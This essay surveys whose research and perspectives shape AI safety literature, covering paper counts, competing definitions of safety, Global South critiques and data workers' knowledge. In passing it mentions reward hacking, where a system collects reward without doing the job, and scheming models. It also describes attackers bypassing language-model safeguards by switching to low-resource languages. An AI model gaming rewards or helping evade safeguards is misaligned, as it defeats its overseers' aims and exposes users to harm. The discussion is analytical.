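# Whose research and perspectives are represented in AI safety literature and curricula

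## The AI safety literature and what it means to be represented in it

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Frontier safety, its narrower sense, covers the most capable systems and the dangers of misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend), deliberate misuse, loss of human control and large-scale catastrophe. The field has its own websites, institutes and courses. A few institutions in rich countries produce much of its best-known work, which some critics regard as unjust exclusion and others think follows largely from where companies build advanced AI.

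### What the literature consists of

Conference papers are the easiest part of the literature to count, because computer scientists publish mainly at conferences and the organisers list every paper they accept. A count from 2026 covers the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. A language model read each title and abstract and classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety, most of them recent.

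| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, is the largest topic, with 657 papers. Policy and governance has 26. Safety overlaps with related areas such as fairness and the explanation of model outputs, so another classifier would sort the papers somewhat differently. The trend still looks solid. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences and classified 6.4% of those accepted in 2025 as safety research.

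Much safety writing never goes through a conference. Researchers post preprints (manuscripts not yet peer reviewed) and argue on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and on the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work. One dataset of alignment research held about three Alignment Forum posts for every paper from the main preprint server. Companies and institutes also publish reports on their own sites, and in some subfields these reports make up nearly all the literature. One example is research on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists the main work on safety cases for alignment and notes that none of it had passed formal peer review, probably because frontier developers work to short deadlines.

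Governments also sponsor part of the literature. The best-known example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which began after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition. Finally, the reading lists of courses and fellowships help settle the canon, meaning the works that people in the field expect one another to know.

So much AI safety writing is informal that it can be hard to say where the field ends, and people often recognise safety work by who produced it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) assembled its sample of safety papers partly from a list of 35 laboratories, including Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety and the UK AI Security Institute, and some individual authors. This shortcut is sensible, but it can skew a study of representation by leaving out papers on the same subject from unlisted universities.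 Personal ties matter as well. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography in which Ahmed and colleagues observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found that close networks and shared jargon gave the community influence but also risked intellectual monoculture.

### Frontier safety and AI ethics

AI ethics is research on the harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance and unfair labour. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace frontier safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that a machine far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the worry into engineering tasks, such as preventing reward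 hacking, where a system collects its reward without doing the job. AI ethics grew from critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. When a system fails, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher looks at the institutions around the system and asks whose interests the objective served. In Roytburg and Miller's set of 6,442 papers, more than 80% of collaborations are between researchers in the same field. This division affects whose work is counted as safety research. Under the usual definitions, a study of a hospital algorithm that refers too few Black patients for care belongs to ethics, so a count of frontier safety papers will miss it, however many people the algorithm harms.

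### "Global South", "Global Majority" and affected communities

"Global South" is a loose label for countries that are poorer or were once colonies. Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025), in *Moving Beyond the Term “Global South” in AI Ethics and Policy*, give the traditional list: Africa; Latin America and the Caribbean; Asia and the Middle East without Israel, Japan and South Korea; and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. Other lists leave out Singapore, Hong Kong or China. China is the second-largest national producer of AI safety articles, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, so a figure for "the Global South" means little unless the reader knows whether it includes China.

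Some writers prefer "Global Majority" or "Majority World" for roughly the same populations, to stress that they are most of humanity. "Affected communities" covers anyone who bears the effects of AI systems, whether or not they do research, including the data workers who label text and images for training. Many of these people live in rich countries, such as immigrants under electronic surveillance in the United States. A well-funded machine-learning professor in São Paulo, however, may not belong to an affected community in any useful sense.

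Radiya-Dixit and Christin argue against treating the Global South as a single category. They interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners of AI ethics and policy, based in countries that included Brazil, Ghana, India, Namibia and the United States, and drew four objections from the interviews. The term lumps together more than 70 countries with different cultures and political systems. People use it as shorthand for being behind, with European data protection law as the standard others have yet to reach. It suggests technological illiteracy, although companies in the United States and Europe depend on minerals, labour and knowledge from these countries. It also presents these countries as markets for products from elsewhere. One South African interviewee, pointing to China's provision of internet cables in Africa, said that China and South Africa both go by the name "Global South" but do not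 mean the same thing by it.

Many of the interviewees use the term anyway. An Ethiopian researcher in Europe said Western readers are much more likely to pay attention to work that uses it, and others said they had to generalise from one country to the whole South before anyone would notice their findings. Radiya-Dixit and Christin doubt that "Majority World" would be a better term for long, since a new name can pick up the old stereotypes. They recommend naming the region, country or community, and using a specific framework, such as Indigenous justice or anti-caste thought, to draw connections between places.

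Twenty interviews, mostly with people in universities and non-profit organisations, can show what a term connotes to those who work with it, but not how often it misleads readers. The objections also apply more strongly to some uses than to others. A claim about what "the Global South" thinks of AI risk is close to meaningless, but a count of authors by country needs some way of grouping countries, and publishing the list of countries in each group addresses the problem.

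### Four senses of representation

The word "represented" is at least as hard to define. Bioethics has had a similar argument for longer, and Pratt and de Vries (2023), in *Where is knowledge from the global South?*, offer a useful breakdown. They write about global health ethics, the branch of bioethics that deals with health and medical research across borders, particularly in poorer countries. They distinguish between who produces the field's knowledge, which theories and concepts those producers apply, and whose voices they seek out in empirical work. They treat the choice of problems as a result of who the producers are. For AI safety, that choice is worth considering separately, which makes four senses of "represented".

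The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* names 34 people as its chair and writers. Nearly all of them list affiliations in North America or Europe, and one works at Beijing-based Concordia AI. More than 30 countries and international bodies, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and Brazil, nominated members of an advisory panel, but the panel "provided technical feedback only". Affiliation does not establish nationality, and several of the writers may come from countries other than those where their employers are based.

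The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, in 2025, discussed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues dropped those subjects from the second edition and narrowed it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement a United Nations scientific panel that considers the broader concerns. That is a fair reason, but the change shows that an international panel does not guarantee a broad list of topics.

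Some people are represented in the literature because their experience serves as evidence. The South African interviewee's remark about internet cables, for example, entered it as data in a work that other people wrote. In health ethics, Pratt and de Vries want researchers to hear from patients, carers, fieldworkers and members of the public as well as from doctors and other professionals. The counterparts in AI would be data workers, or people who have had a benefit claim refused by software.

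*The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* includes an account by Marie-Therese Png, then a doctoral student at Oxford, of interning at the AI company DeepMind. Png worked there on value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems acceptable values. Most earlier work had relied on Western political philosophy, but Png tried to frame the problem using Buddhist and Confucian ethics, Indigenous philosophies and the African tradition of Ubuntu.

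Representation can improve in one of these senses without improving in the others. A researcher in Lagos who publishes an interpretability paper in the standard style improves it in the first sense and perhaps in no other. A team in Boston that interviews Kenyan data workers improves it in the third sense without changing who writes. Pratt and de Vries use the term "epistemic location" for the tradition a scholar thinks from, which can differ from where the scholar lives. They borrow the philosopher Paulin Hountondji's idea of extraversion, an orientation towards outside authorities, which they think journals encourage. Ethicists at African universities need to publish in leading international journals to advance their careers, and the surest way to get accepted may be to write as a European colleague would. So a field could gain more authors from Africa without its ideas changing much.

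Some senses of representation are also easier to measure than others. Researchers count author addresses because they are on a paper's first page, but they have to read the paper to find out whose experience or theories it relies on. Pratt and de Vries report that existing data on their field cover only authors and journals.

### Epistemic injustice and the reasons for caring

Critics who call the imbalance unjust often draw on the idea of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people as knowers, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker made well known in a 2007 book. Fricker's central case is testimonial injustice, in which a hearer's prejudice leads them to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. McGlynn's *Epistemic Injustice* retells one of the milder examples, in which scientists at a conference dismiss a philosopher of science's accurate claims about recent results because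 they come from a philosopher. Fricker classes such cases as incidental because the prejudice does not affect the philosopher in other settings, such as at a bank or during a police stop. Prejudices about race, gender or class do affect people in many parts of their lives, and Fricker calls the injustices they produce systematic.

Pratt and de Vries mention peer reviewers who ask scholars from the Global South to show how their work is relevant to work in the North, and reviewers who explain a scholar's own culture to them because they assume the scholar is a foreigner there.

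Injustice can also arise without a prejudiced hearer. Schools, books, internet access and expert advice are unevenly distributed, and people who lack them know less and can contribute less. Fricker at first set this aside as not distinctively epistemic, because she saw knowledge here as one more good, like housing, that some people have too little of. Coady (2010), in *Two concepts of epistemic injustice*, treated the unjust distribution of knowledge as a form of epistemic injustice in its own right, and Fricker later conceded the point. Mudd and Bobadilla develop the idea in *Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice*. They hold that people are wronged when others unfairly leave them in ignorance or error about things that concern them, and that justice requires everyone to have a real opportunity both to draw on the common stock of knowledge and to add to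 it. Formal access may not be enough, since a public library is of little use to someone whose poverty leaves them no chance to visit it.

Credibility injustice and distributive injustice require different evidence. To show a credibility injustice, a critic needs evidence that readers or reviewers treat comparable work differently because of who wrote it. A distributive injustice can exist without such bias, but the critic must argue that the distribution is unfair as well as unequal. A low share of authors from some region is a reason to look for both kinds of injustice, but it isn't enough to prove either.

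This discussion gives two reasons to care about representation. The first is fairness to the people who might be left out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* presents the ability to give knowledge to others as central to being human, so a person who is unfairly disbelieved is wronged even if no other harm follows. The second is that the hearer fails to learn what the speaker knows. The encyclopedia's example is postnatal depression, a serious illness that went unrecognised when women described what they were going through to husbands and doctors who had no concept for it. If something similar happens with AI, a literature that draws on few places will give a poorer picture of the risks.

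These reasons can lead to different conclusions in practice. Someone who cares only about knowledge of risk might be content with good interviews in twenty countries, all written up in Berkeley, but someone who cares about fairness would not. The argument from knowledge is easier to test, because it implies that wider participation will turn up hazards or failures that the existing literature has missed.

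### The view that authors cluster around their subject

The main contrary view is that researchers in any field tend to gather near what they study. Most permafrost experts live in cold countries, and few people would call that unjust. Frontier AI comes from a handful of companies, mostly in the United States with others in Britain and China, and some safety research needs unreleased models, training records, and engineers who know why a system behaves as it does, all of which only those companies have. On this view, safety authors should be compared with the people who work on advanced AI, and comparing them with the world's population makes the field look worse than it is. Defenders can add that a technique for detecting deception in a model works the same way whoever invented it.

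The theory that safety research depends on physical closeness to a frontier company has some support. In the 2026 conference count, Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. But of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text was available, only about 600 had a confirmed link to any of the safety organisations, programmes or funders on the count's list. Even allowing for missed links, most safety papers at these conferences seem to come from people outside those groups, so physical closeness to a frontier company cannot be a general requirement. China also fits the theory poorly. It builds advanced models, yet the Emerging Technology Observatory finds that Chinese authors are less common in safety research than in AI research as a whole, though its data covers only articles with an English title or abstract.

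Global health ethics is a harder test, because much of what it studies happens in poorer countries. Pratt and de Vries cite a review by Robson and colleagues of 172 articles in the field. Authors in high-income countries wrote 151 of them (88%) without a co-author from a poorer country, authors in low- and middle-income countries wrote eight on their own, and the remaining 13 were collaborations. The authors were clustered away from much of what they studied, most likely because of where the money, universities and journals were. In AI safety, the money, universities and companies are mostly in the same few places, so a map of authors cannot by itself show whether they clustered there naturally or whether people elsewhere were excluded.

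The contrary view is strongest if the object of study is the model itself, which sits in a data centre. If the object also includes what happens once people use the model, it is spread much more widely, though still unevenly. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Low use doesn't mean low exposure, since AI affects data workers who label violent text for a living even if nobody near them uses a chatbot.

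## How the definition of safety decides which research counts

How the field defines safety determines whether AI safety covers only the model or also what happens once people use it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the definition matters because a discipline's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and who enters public debate as an expert. They favour a simple definition, on which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems is safety research. Many safety researchers would probably agree with this definition if asked, but in practice the field often applies a narrower one and treats papers on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal.

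### From a definition to a bibliography

The narrow definition gets much of its influence from the companies that build the most advanced models. These companies publish frameworks listing the dangers that would make them add safeguards or hold a model back. According to Silva and Oduro, the lists are much alike and cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Nvidia's framework also covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use, but most frameworks have no threshold for such harms. The frameworks affect which tests researchers build, and Silva and Oduro think the tests then affect which research can get funded and published.

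Suppose a researcher in Nairobi publishes a paper showing that a translation model turns "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a Kenyan language. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel has described machines making this error. A reader who holds the narrow definition of safety will file the researcher's paper under ethics, or perhaps under health policy or development, even if they think it is excellent, because nobody attacked the model and it did not escape anyone's control.

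Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) compiled a bibliography of AI safety for *AI Safety for Everyone*, and described their method in enough detail to show where a paper can be excluded. They searched two large databases for work on AI whose title, abstract or keywords contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 papers they considered highly influential. The databases gave them 2,666 papers and the citations gave them 117. They then removed papers that did not state a clear need for safe AI algorithms, and papers tied to one narrow application without wider lessons, which left 383.

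The paper from Nairobi could be excluded at any of these points. Its abstract might mention errors and patients without using any of the three word stems, it probably has no citation link to the 11 starting papers, and a reviewer might find it too specific to medical translation. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want a more inclusive field, so the exclusion would not be due to hostility. Any later literature review based on such a bibliography will have the same gap.

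### Silva and Oduro's count

Silva and Oduro measured this sorting on a large scale. They drew on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he represented all of humanity. They therefore expected AI safety research to leave out harm to Black people. They also specified which results would contradict this expectation, such as research on race at the mainstream conferences increasing along with safety research.

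Their 69,290 papers are the main-track papers with usable abstracts that the ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Four machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) supply 76.5% of the papers. Three others cover language technology, and the remaining three (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO), which cover AI ethics and society, supply only 2.5%.

Language models did the coding in two stages, working from titles and abstracts. In the first stage a model put each paper into one of four classes:

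- safety, in the narrow frontier sense
- ethics
- reliability and explanation, for narrower or already deployed systems
- general machine learning

The model's instructions were to keep a paper as safety or ethics when in doubt, and it kept 3,172 safety candidates and 5,202 ethics candidates. In the second stage, a related model with a much longer prompt dropped papers in which safety or ethics was only a side note, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The second model also recorded each paper's topic, methods and evidence, whether the abstract mentioned harm to people or social groups, and how it treated race.

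Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025. Harm to people or social groups appears in 11.3% of safety abstracts and 77.8% of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset, and none mentions Black or African-diaspora communities by name. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 42 (1%) are mainly about Global South or decolonial perspectives.

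The two classes also rely on different methods and evidence. One paper can count in several rows of the table.

| Method or evidence | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of people | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| Data from participants | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| Audits of a system | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Cases from deployed systems | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| Attacks on models | 3.5% | 21.4% |
| Analysis of model internals | 2.2% | 37.6% |
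| Automated metrics | 68.5% | 93.8% |

Safety papers almost never study people or systems in use. Ethics papers do so several times as often, but still not very often, and most of them also rely on automated metrics. So someone who wants research to draw more on the testimony of affected communities has reason to criticize both fields.

To check the coding, Silva and Oduro ran a second model from a different developer on samples of the papers. They report how often the two models agreed, and also Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

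κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. The models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to stay in the study, but most papers passed that test, so two coders labeling at random in the same proportions would also have agreed often. Kappa is only 0.46, which implies chance agreement of about 72%. Agreement was higher on the labels behind the main findings, with kappas of 0.70 for mentions of harm to people and 0.91 for naming Black communities.

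One of the two authors then judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed and sided with the original coding on 96 (73%). This is somewhat reassuring, but the judge was not independent, and nobody checked papers on which both models might have made the same mistake. When the original coding was wrong about whether a paper named Black communities, it had missed one that did, so the study's total of 77 such papers, all in ethics, is a minimum.

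### Which results follow from the definition

Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition that companies use to see what it leaves out. This choice makes some of their results almost inevitable.

The clearest case is the gap between the 11.3% of safety papers and the 77.8% of ethics papers that mention harm to people. The study defines ethics as research on harm to people and groups, so most ethics papers will mention such harm. Its instructions to the model also said that catastrophic risk alone does not count as harm to people. A paper on stopping terrorists from using a chatbot to start a pandemic would therefore count as mentioning no harm to people, even though it aims to keep people alive. The differences within safety are more informative. Only 2% of interpretability papers mention harm to people, compared with 22% of papers on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its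 weaknesses.

The definition of safety also partly determines the findings on race, as Silva and Oduro acknowledge. Their rules classify research on social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treats bias mainly as a frontier safety problem. They offer three further measures that they consider independent of the class labels. The first is how often safety papers mention race, but this isn't independent, since the labels determine which papers are safety papers. The second is the vocabulary of the 254 papers that focus on race, of which only three describe the harm in safety terms. This is better evidence, although the model had each paper's class when it coded the vocabulary. The third is where those 254 papers appeared, which doesn't depend on how safety is defined. The three ethics conferences published 139 of them, or 55%, and the four machine-learning conferences, which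 are about thirty times as large, published 30.

Silva and Oduro list studies which found that hate-speech classifiers, alignment training and detoxification (training a model to avoid toxic language) harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These methods are safety tools, so evidence that they fail some users would seem to be safety research on any definition, but the researchers framed it as ethics.

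The figure of 42 papers on the Global South needs the most careful interpretation. The coding scheme had a Global South category for ethics papers but not for safety papers, so no safety paper could be counted there. Each paper also had only one main topic, so a study of unfair lending in India would probably count as fairness. The figure also doesn't measure where authors live, since a paper from Accra on attacks against language models counts as a paper on attacks.

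The growth of safety research, however, is well supported, since the separate count of three conferences described earlier found a similar rise. The field's measured size depends on how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro compared their screening with that of Roytburg and Miller, who used a broader definition. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro's model put only 27.3% in safety. It moved 31.0% to reliability, 32.1% to general machine learning, and most of the rest to ethics. The two teams agreed on 81.1% of the ethics papers.

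Few of the safety papers address catastrophe, either. Biological risk, dangerous capabilities, scheming by models and methods for controlling them account for 28 of the 2,182, or 1.3%. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72%. Under the rules, interpretability counts as safety even when the researcher studied a toy model, while a paper on a large model that misjudges job applicants usually doesn't count. So a concern with extreme danger can't fully explain what counts as safety at these conferences. Most of the included papers study models but not the people who use them.

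Some of the missing work on catastrophe surely exists elsewhere, because Silva and Oduro left out preprints, company reports, workshops, journals, dataset and benchmark tracks, and "Findings" papers, which language-technology conferences publish outside the main programme. They also coded only abstracts, so their count misses discussions of race or a particular country that appear only in the body of a paper. Silva and Oduro reply that an abstract shows what researchers in a field choose to put forward. That is fair, but it means the figures describe how researchers present their work more than everything they studied.

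Silva and Oduro go beyond their counts to explain the pattern, concluding that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed rather than how severely. They connect this to a history that other scholars trace from the eugenics movement to AI safety. Their coding did not measure severity, and abstracts rarely reveal motives, so a reader can accept the counts without accepting that history.

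### Wider definitions

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, treat AI safety as covering significant threats that AI poses to the security of people and the environment. They group African cases under the three headings used in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks). Under malicious use, they discuss police cameras with facial recognition in Uganda and AI-generated hate speech during the Tigray war in Ethiopia. Malfunctions include the errors of models trained mostly on American and European data. Systemic risks include the loss of outsourced office work, around which Kenya and Ghana have built an industry, and the electronic waste that reaches sites such as Agbogbloshie in Accra.

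Their plan has five parts: regulation based on human rights, an African AI Safety Institute, public education, an annual African Union forum, and an early-warning system for disinformation with tests in more than 25 African languages. They want the institute to evaluate frontier models as well as local ones. They also cite an index that found evidence of any work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries, though its data stop in November 2023.

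A definition this wide is hard to limit. One of the paper's examples is the Nigerian government's request for access to Twitter's systems so that it could delete posts, which may well be censorship but has little to do with AI. A field that covers every digital harm would have trouble deciding what its members should read.

Orembo, who works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa, distinguishes more sharply between model risks and deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive its testers or help with a cyberattack. Deployment risks come from the combination of a system, the institution using it and the society around it. Orembo's examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, and automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal. The same model can pass every frontier test in one country and cause harm in another.

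Orembo argues that this happens because safety measures assume working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and an active press. A company's transparency report is much less useful unless a journalist reads it and a regulator acts on it. Testing an AI system under local conditions would help with deployment decisions that have to be made before the courts improve, even if the fault lies with the courts and regulators and fixing them would help more than any test. Orembo gives examples of such failures but does not try to measure how often they occur. As a remedy, Orembo proposes a regional institute under the African Union, since few of the continent's 54 countries could staff one alone.

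A third set of proposals comes from a Brookings Institution series on AI safety in the Global Majority. In its opening essay, *A new writing series*, Okolo (2025) criticises the dominant discussion for favouring abstract future scenarios over harms that marginalised people already suffer. In the transcript of Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), the contributors disagreed about what safety is. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, speaking for Oceania, said that the safety movement had failed and that safety means controlling present damage, such as the water and power that data centres consume. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies wanted a broad definition that included control over local data and economic resilience. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, which trains African researchers in AI safety, defined the field as preventing societal harm from frontier systems. Jam Kraprayoon,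 writing on Southeast Asia, focused on AI that could strengthen criminal hackers. Maia Levy Daniel said that Latin America had no clear definition of the term and that Spanish had no perfect translation for it.

So there is no single Southern definition of AI safety for the field to adopt. Definitions differ in which systems they cover and which harms. Company frameworks are narrow on both. Chege's definition is narrow on systems and wide on harms, while Orembo's is wide on both. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that peer-reviewed safety research goes well beyond existential risk, but the largest group of papers in their review dealt with noise and outliers in data, and much of the rest with safe control of machines. If the field widened only to include more of this technical work, it would gain many engineers but very few people who study welfare offices.

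### The case for a narrow definition

A narrow definition of safety can be a division of labour, in which a safety researcher is not at fault for never writing about hiring algorithms. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) separates existential safety from the safety of present-day systems, which it treats as posing no existential risk. Solutions to present problems may carry over to stronger systems, but a method that works now and fails later could create false confidence, so somebody needs to study the later problem directly. ARCHES also allows that ethical questions about who governs AI could become matters of existential safety as the technology gains influence.

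The argument is good as long as research classed as ethics also gets done and heard. Conferences offer some support for it, since they had almost as many papers on ethics as on safety in 2025. Outside the conferences, though, the word "safety" brings advantages. Governments have founded AI safety institutes and held AI safety summits, and a researcher whose subject counts as ethics has a weaker claim to a place there. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore want political discussions of safety to include people who work on social harms, and each project to be judged on its merits. But someone who accepts their wide definition could still judge that preventing extinction has the greatest merit and fund the same work as before.

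The other main argument is that a catastrophe would affect everyone. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make this case from a Global South perspective in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. They define highly capable AI as systems that match or outperform people at economically valuable tasks. They argue that such systems would harm Global South countries more than others, and describe six dangers.

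- Automation could bring outsourced work back to rich countries and remove the advantage of cheap labour.
- AI weapons could make the armed conflicts in these countries far more damaging.
- Governments with weak courts could use AI to make repression permanent.
- People could become easier to manipulate, since surveys find greater trust in AI in countries such as Brazil and India than in richer ones.
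- Western values could become more dominant, because developers build them into models through training data and human feedback.
- Misaligned systems could cause mass death, and possibly human extinction.

Abungu and colleagues think mass death from AI would be especially unjust in countries that had neither built the technology nor received most of its benefits. They also doubt that national regulation would protect people much, because people could get round a ban with a virtual private network and the data centres might be abroad. They conclude that general concern about AI is not enough, and that Global South governments should try to influence highly capable AI while companies are still developing it and appoint expert groups specifically on that subject. This challenges the wider definitions of safety, since a body responsible for every harm from AI might never get round to the most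 advanced systems.

The argument is difficult to test because it rests on forecasts and on broad generalisations about more than 130 countries. It also supports the frontier agenda only in part. Abungu and colleagues are concerned with the same systems as the frontier companies, but most of their six dangers are political, economic or cultural, which company frameworks leave out. They also did not have to choose between the frontier and African agendas. Cecil Abungu is also an author of the African agenda paper, as is Sumaya Nur Adan. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) had earlier considered the part that Global South countries could play in governing catastrophic AI risk.

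Even if a catastrophe would harm everyone, it doesn't follow that everyone needs to help prevent it. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* describes the opposing argument that only a few countries need to coordinate, because they produce most of the cutting-edge AI. This may be right about who has to sign an agreement, but it is less convincing about who has useful knowledge. Kraprayoon pointed out that anyone testing whether AI would help cybercriminals needs to know how they work today, and many of them operate from scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia. Local expertise would improve the test even if the evaluator cared only about frontier risks.

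### Whether catastrophic risk crowds out present harms

Critics of the narrow definition often say that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms that are already happening, and they can point to prominent people who rank catastrophe above those harms. Silva and Oduro quote the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. When asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct, the other issues "cease to even matter".

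Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. The study had 10,800 participants, according to *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a forum post that welcomed the result. People exposed to apocalyptic warnings remained concerned about present threats such as bias, misinformation and job loss, and still worried more about these than about distant threats. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

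The forum post presents this result as refuting the claim about distraction. The result does refute one version of the claim, that hearing about extinction makes people forget about discrimination. But the experiment did not test whether catastrophic risk takes money, jobs or officials' time away from work on present harms. That could happen even if the public worries about both, because a foundation cannot spend the same grant twice.

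Silva and Oduro's figures provide some evidence that safety has not displaced ethics outright at conferences. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and their share held steady as safety grew. If safety had pushed ethics out, that share should have dropped. Most of the growth was in safety, however, and nobody can tell from these figures how much ethics would have grown otherwise. Neither study settles whether safety has displaced ethics in funding and political attention.

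### Multilingual safety

Some research counts as safety on almost any definition. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) reviews evidence that language models' safeguards, which developers build and test mostly in English, weaken in languages with less training data. They also weaken when people mix two languages in one sentence, as many speakers of Hindi and English do every day. This matters to people worried about misuse, because an attacker who fails in English can try again in Bengali or Swahili, and to people worried about fairness, because speakers of those languages get a less safe product. Fixing it calls for researchers who know the languages well. Two of the paper's three authors work in India, and the paper recommends methods that adjust only a small part of a model, which researchers without much computing power can use.

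The sorting has an effect even here. Silva and Oduro's count would have missed some of the research that Banerjee and colleagues build on, because one of the main studies appeared as a Findings paper and Banerjee and colleagues cite another as a preprint. They also discuss answers that pass the usual tests for toxic language but that local annotators judge insulting to their culture. These answers involve no attacker and no dangerous capability, so they don't obviously fit the narrow definition. A researcher in Kharagpur who wants a safety audience therefore has good reason to put the security vulnerability in the title and discuss the insults in a later section.

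## Whether the knowledge of affected communities becomes evidence

Annotators who recognise an insult that a toxicity test has missed know something that most researchers don't. Before anyone can cite that knowledge, somebody has to record it, put it into a form that researchers accept, and attach an author's name. Most of what affected communities know about AI probably never goes through all these steps. Content moderators in Kenya, who screen violent and abusive posts for companies such as Meta, are a useful example because several have published what they know under their own names.

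### What data workers know

Content moderators produce training data as they clean up websites. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) points out that hate speech detection software learns from moderators' decisions. Some have also worked on chatbots. Mophat Okinyi, a member of the African Content Moderators Union, helped train ChatGPT during its development, according to the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own workplaces.

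These workers know how the labels in a dataset came about. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) worked with Okinyi and four other union members on *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*. The moderators described struggling to be both fast and accurate when many posts came in. Mistakes counted against them, but they never saw their scores. If the office was short of staff, they had to stay until they had finished every task, sometimes after public transport had stopped. A researcher who downloads the finished dataset sees the labels but not these conditions. The study did not measure how many labels were wrong, but anyone who relies on a filter trained on such labels has a reason to find out.

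Employers don't always listen to moderators either. Tighanimine and colleagues cite research on outsourcing companies that found quality analysts and "subject matter experts" have more standing than moderators, even when the moderators have relevant knowledge. This resembles testimonial injustice, although an office hierarchy could produce the same result without the prejudice that Fricker's account requires.

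### From a job in Nairobi to a reference

Between 2023 and 2025 the Data Workers' Inquiry paid 25 workers from ten countries to investigate data work. They produced 21 works, including comics, podcasts and written reports. Miceli and colleagues, who organised the project, describe how Botlhokwa Ranta made one. Ranta grew up in Johannesburg and moved to Nairobi in 2021 to moderate Meta's content for the outsourcing company Sama. She wanted to document what migrant women there went through, including sexual violence and dependence on the employer for a visa.

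Secrecy agreements can stop a project like this before it starts. The Sama agreements that Tighanimine and colleagues obtained cover information about employees and the company's operations. They last for five years after a worker leaves and allow the company to seek a court order against anyone who breaks them. Sama had not given the workers copies when it hired them, so they could not easily check what they were free to discuss. Such agreements probably keep many people from giving accounts, but nobody can count how many.

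Ranta persuaded her colleagues to talk. In *Data Workers' Inquiry*, an interview on the German news site Netzpolitik, Miceli said that workers who interview other workers know what to ask and gain their trust at once. Preparing the interviews for publication was harder. Ranta had never taken on such a project and at times felt overwhelmed. The organisers helped her structure the material, hired a copyeditor and introduced her to illustrators. Local lawyers checked the resulting zine, a short illustrated magazine, before it came out.

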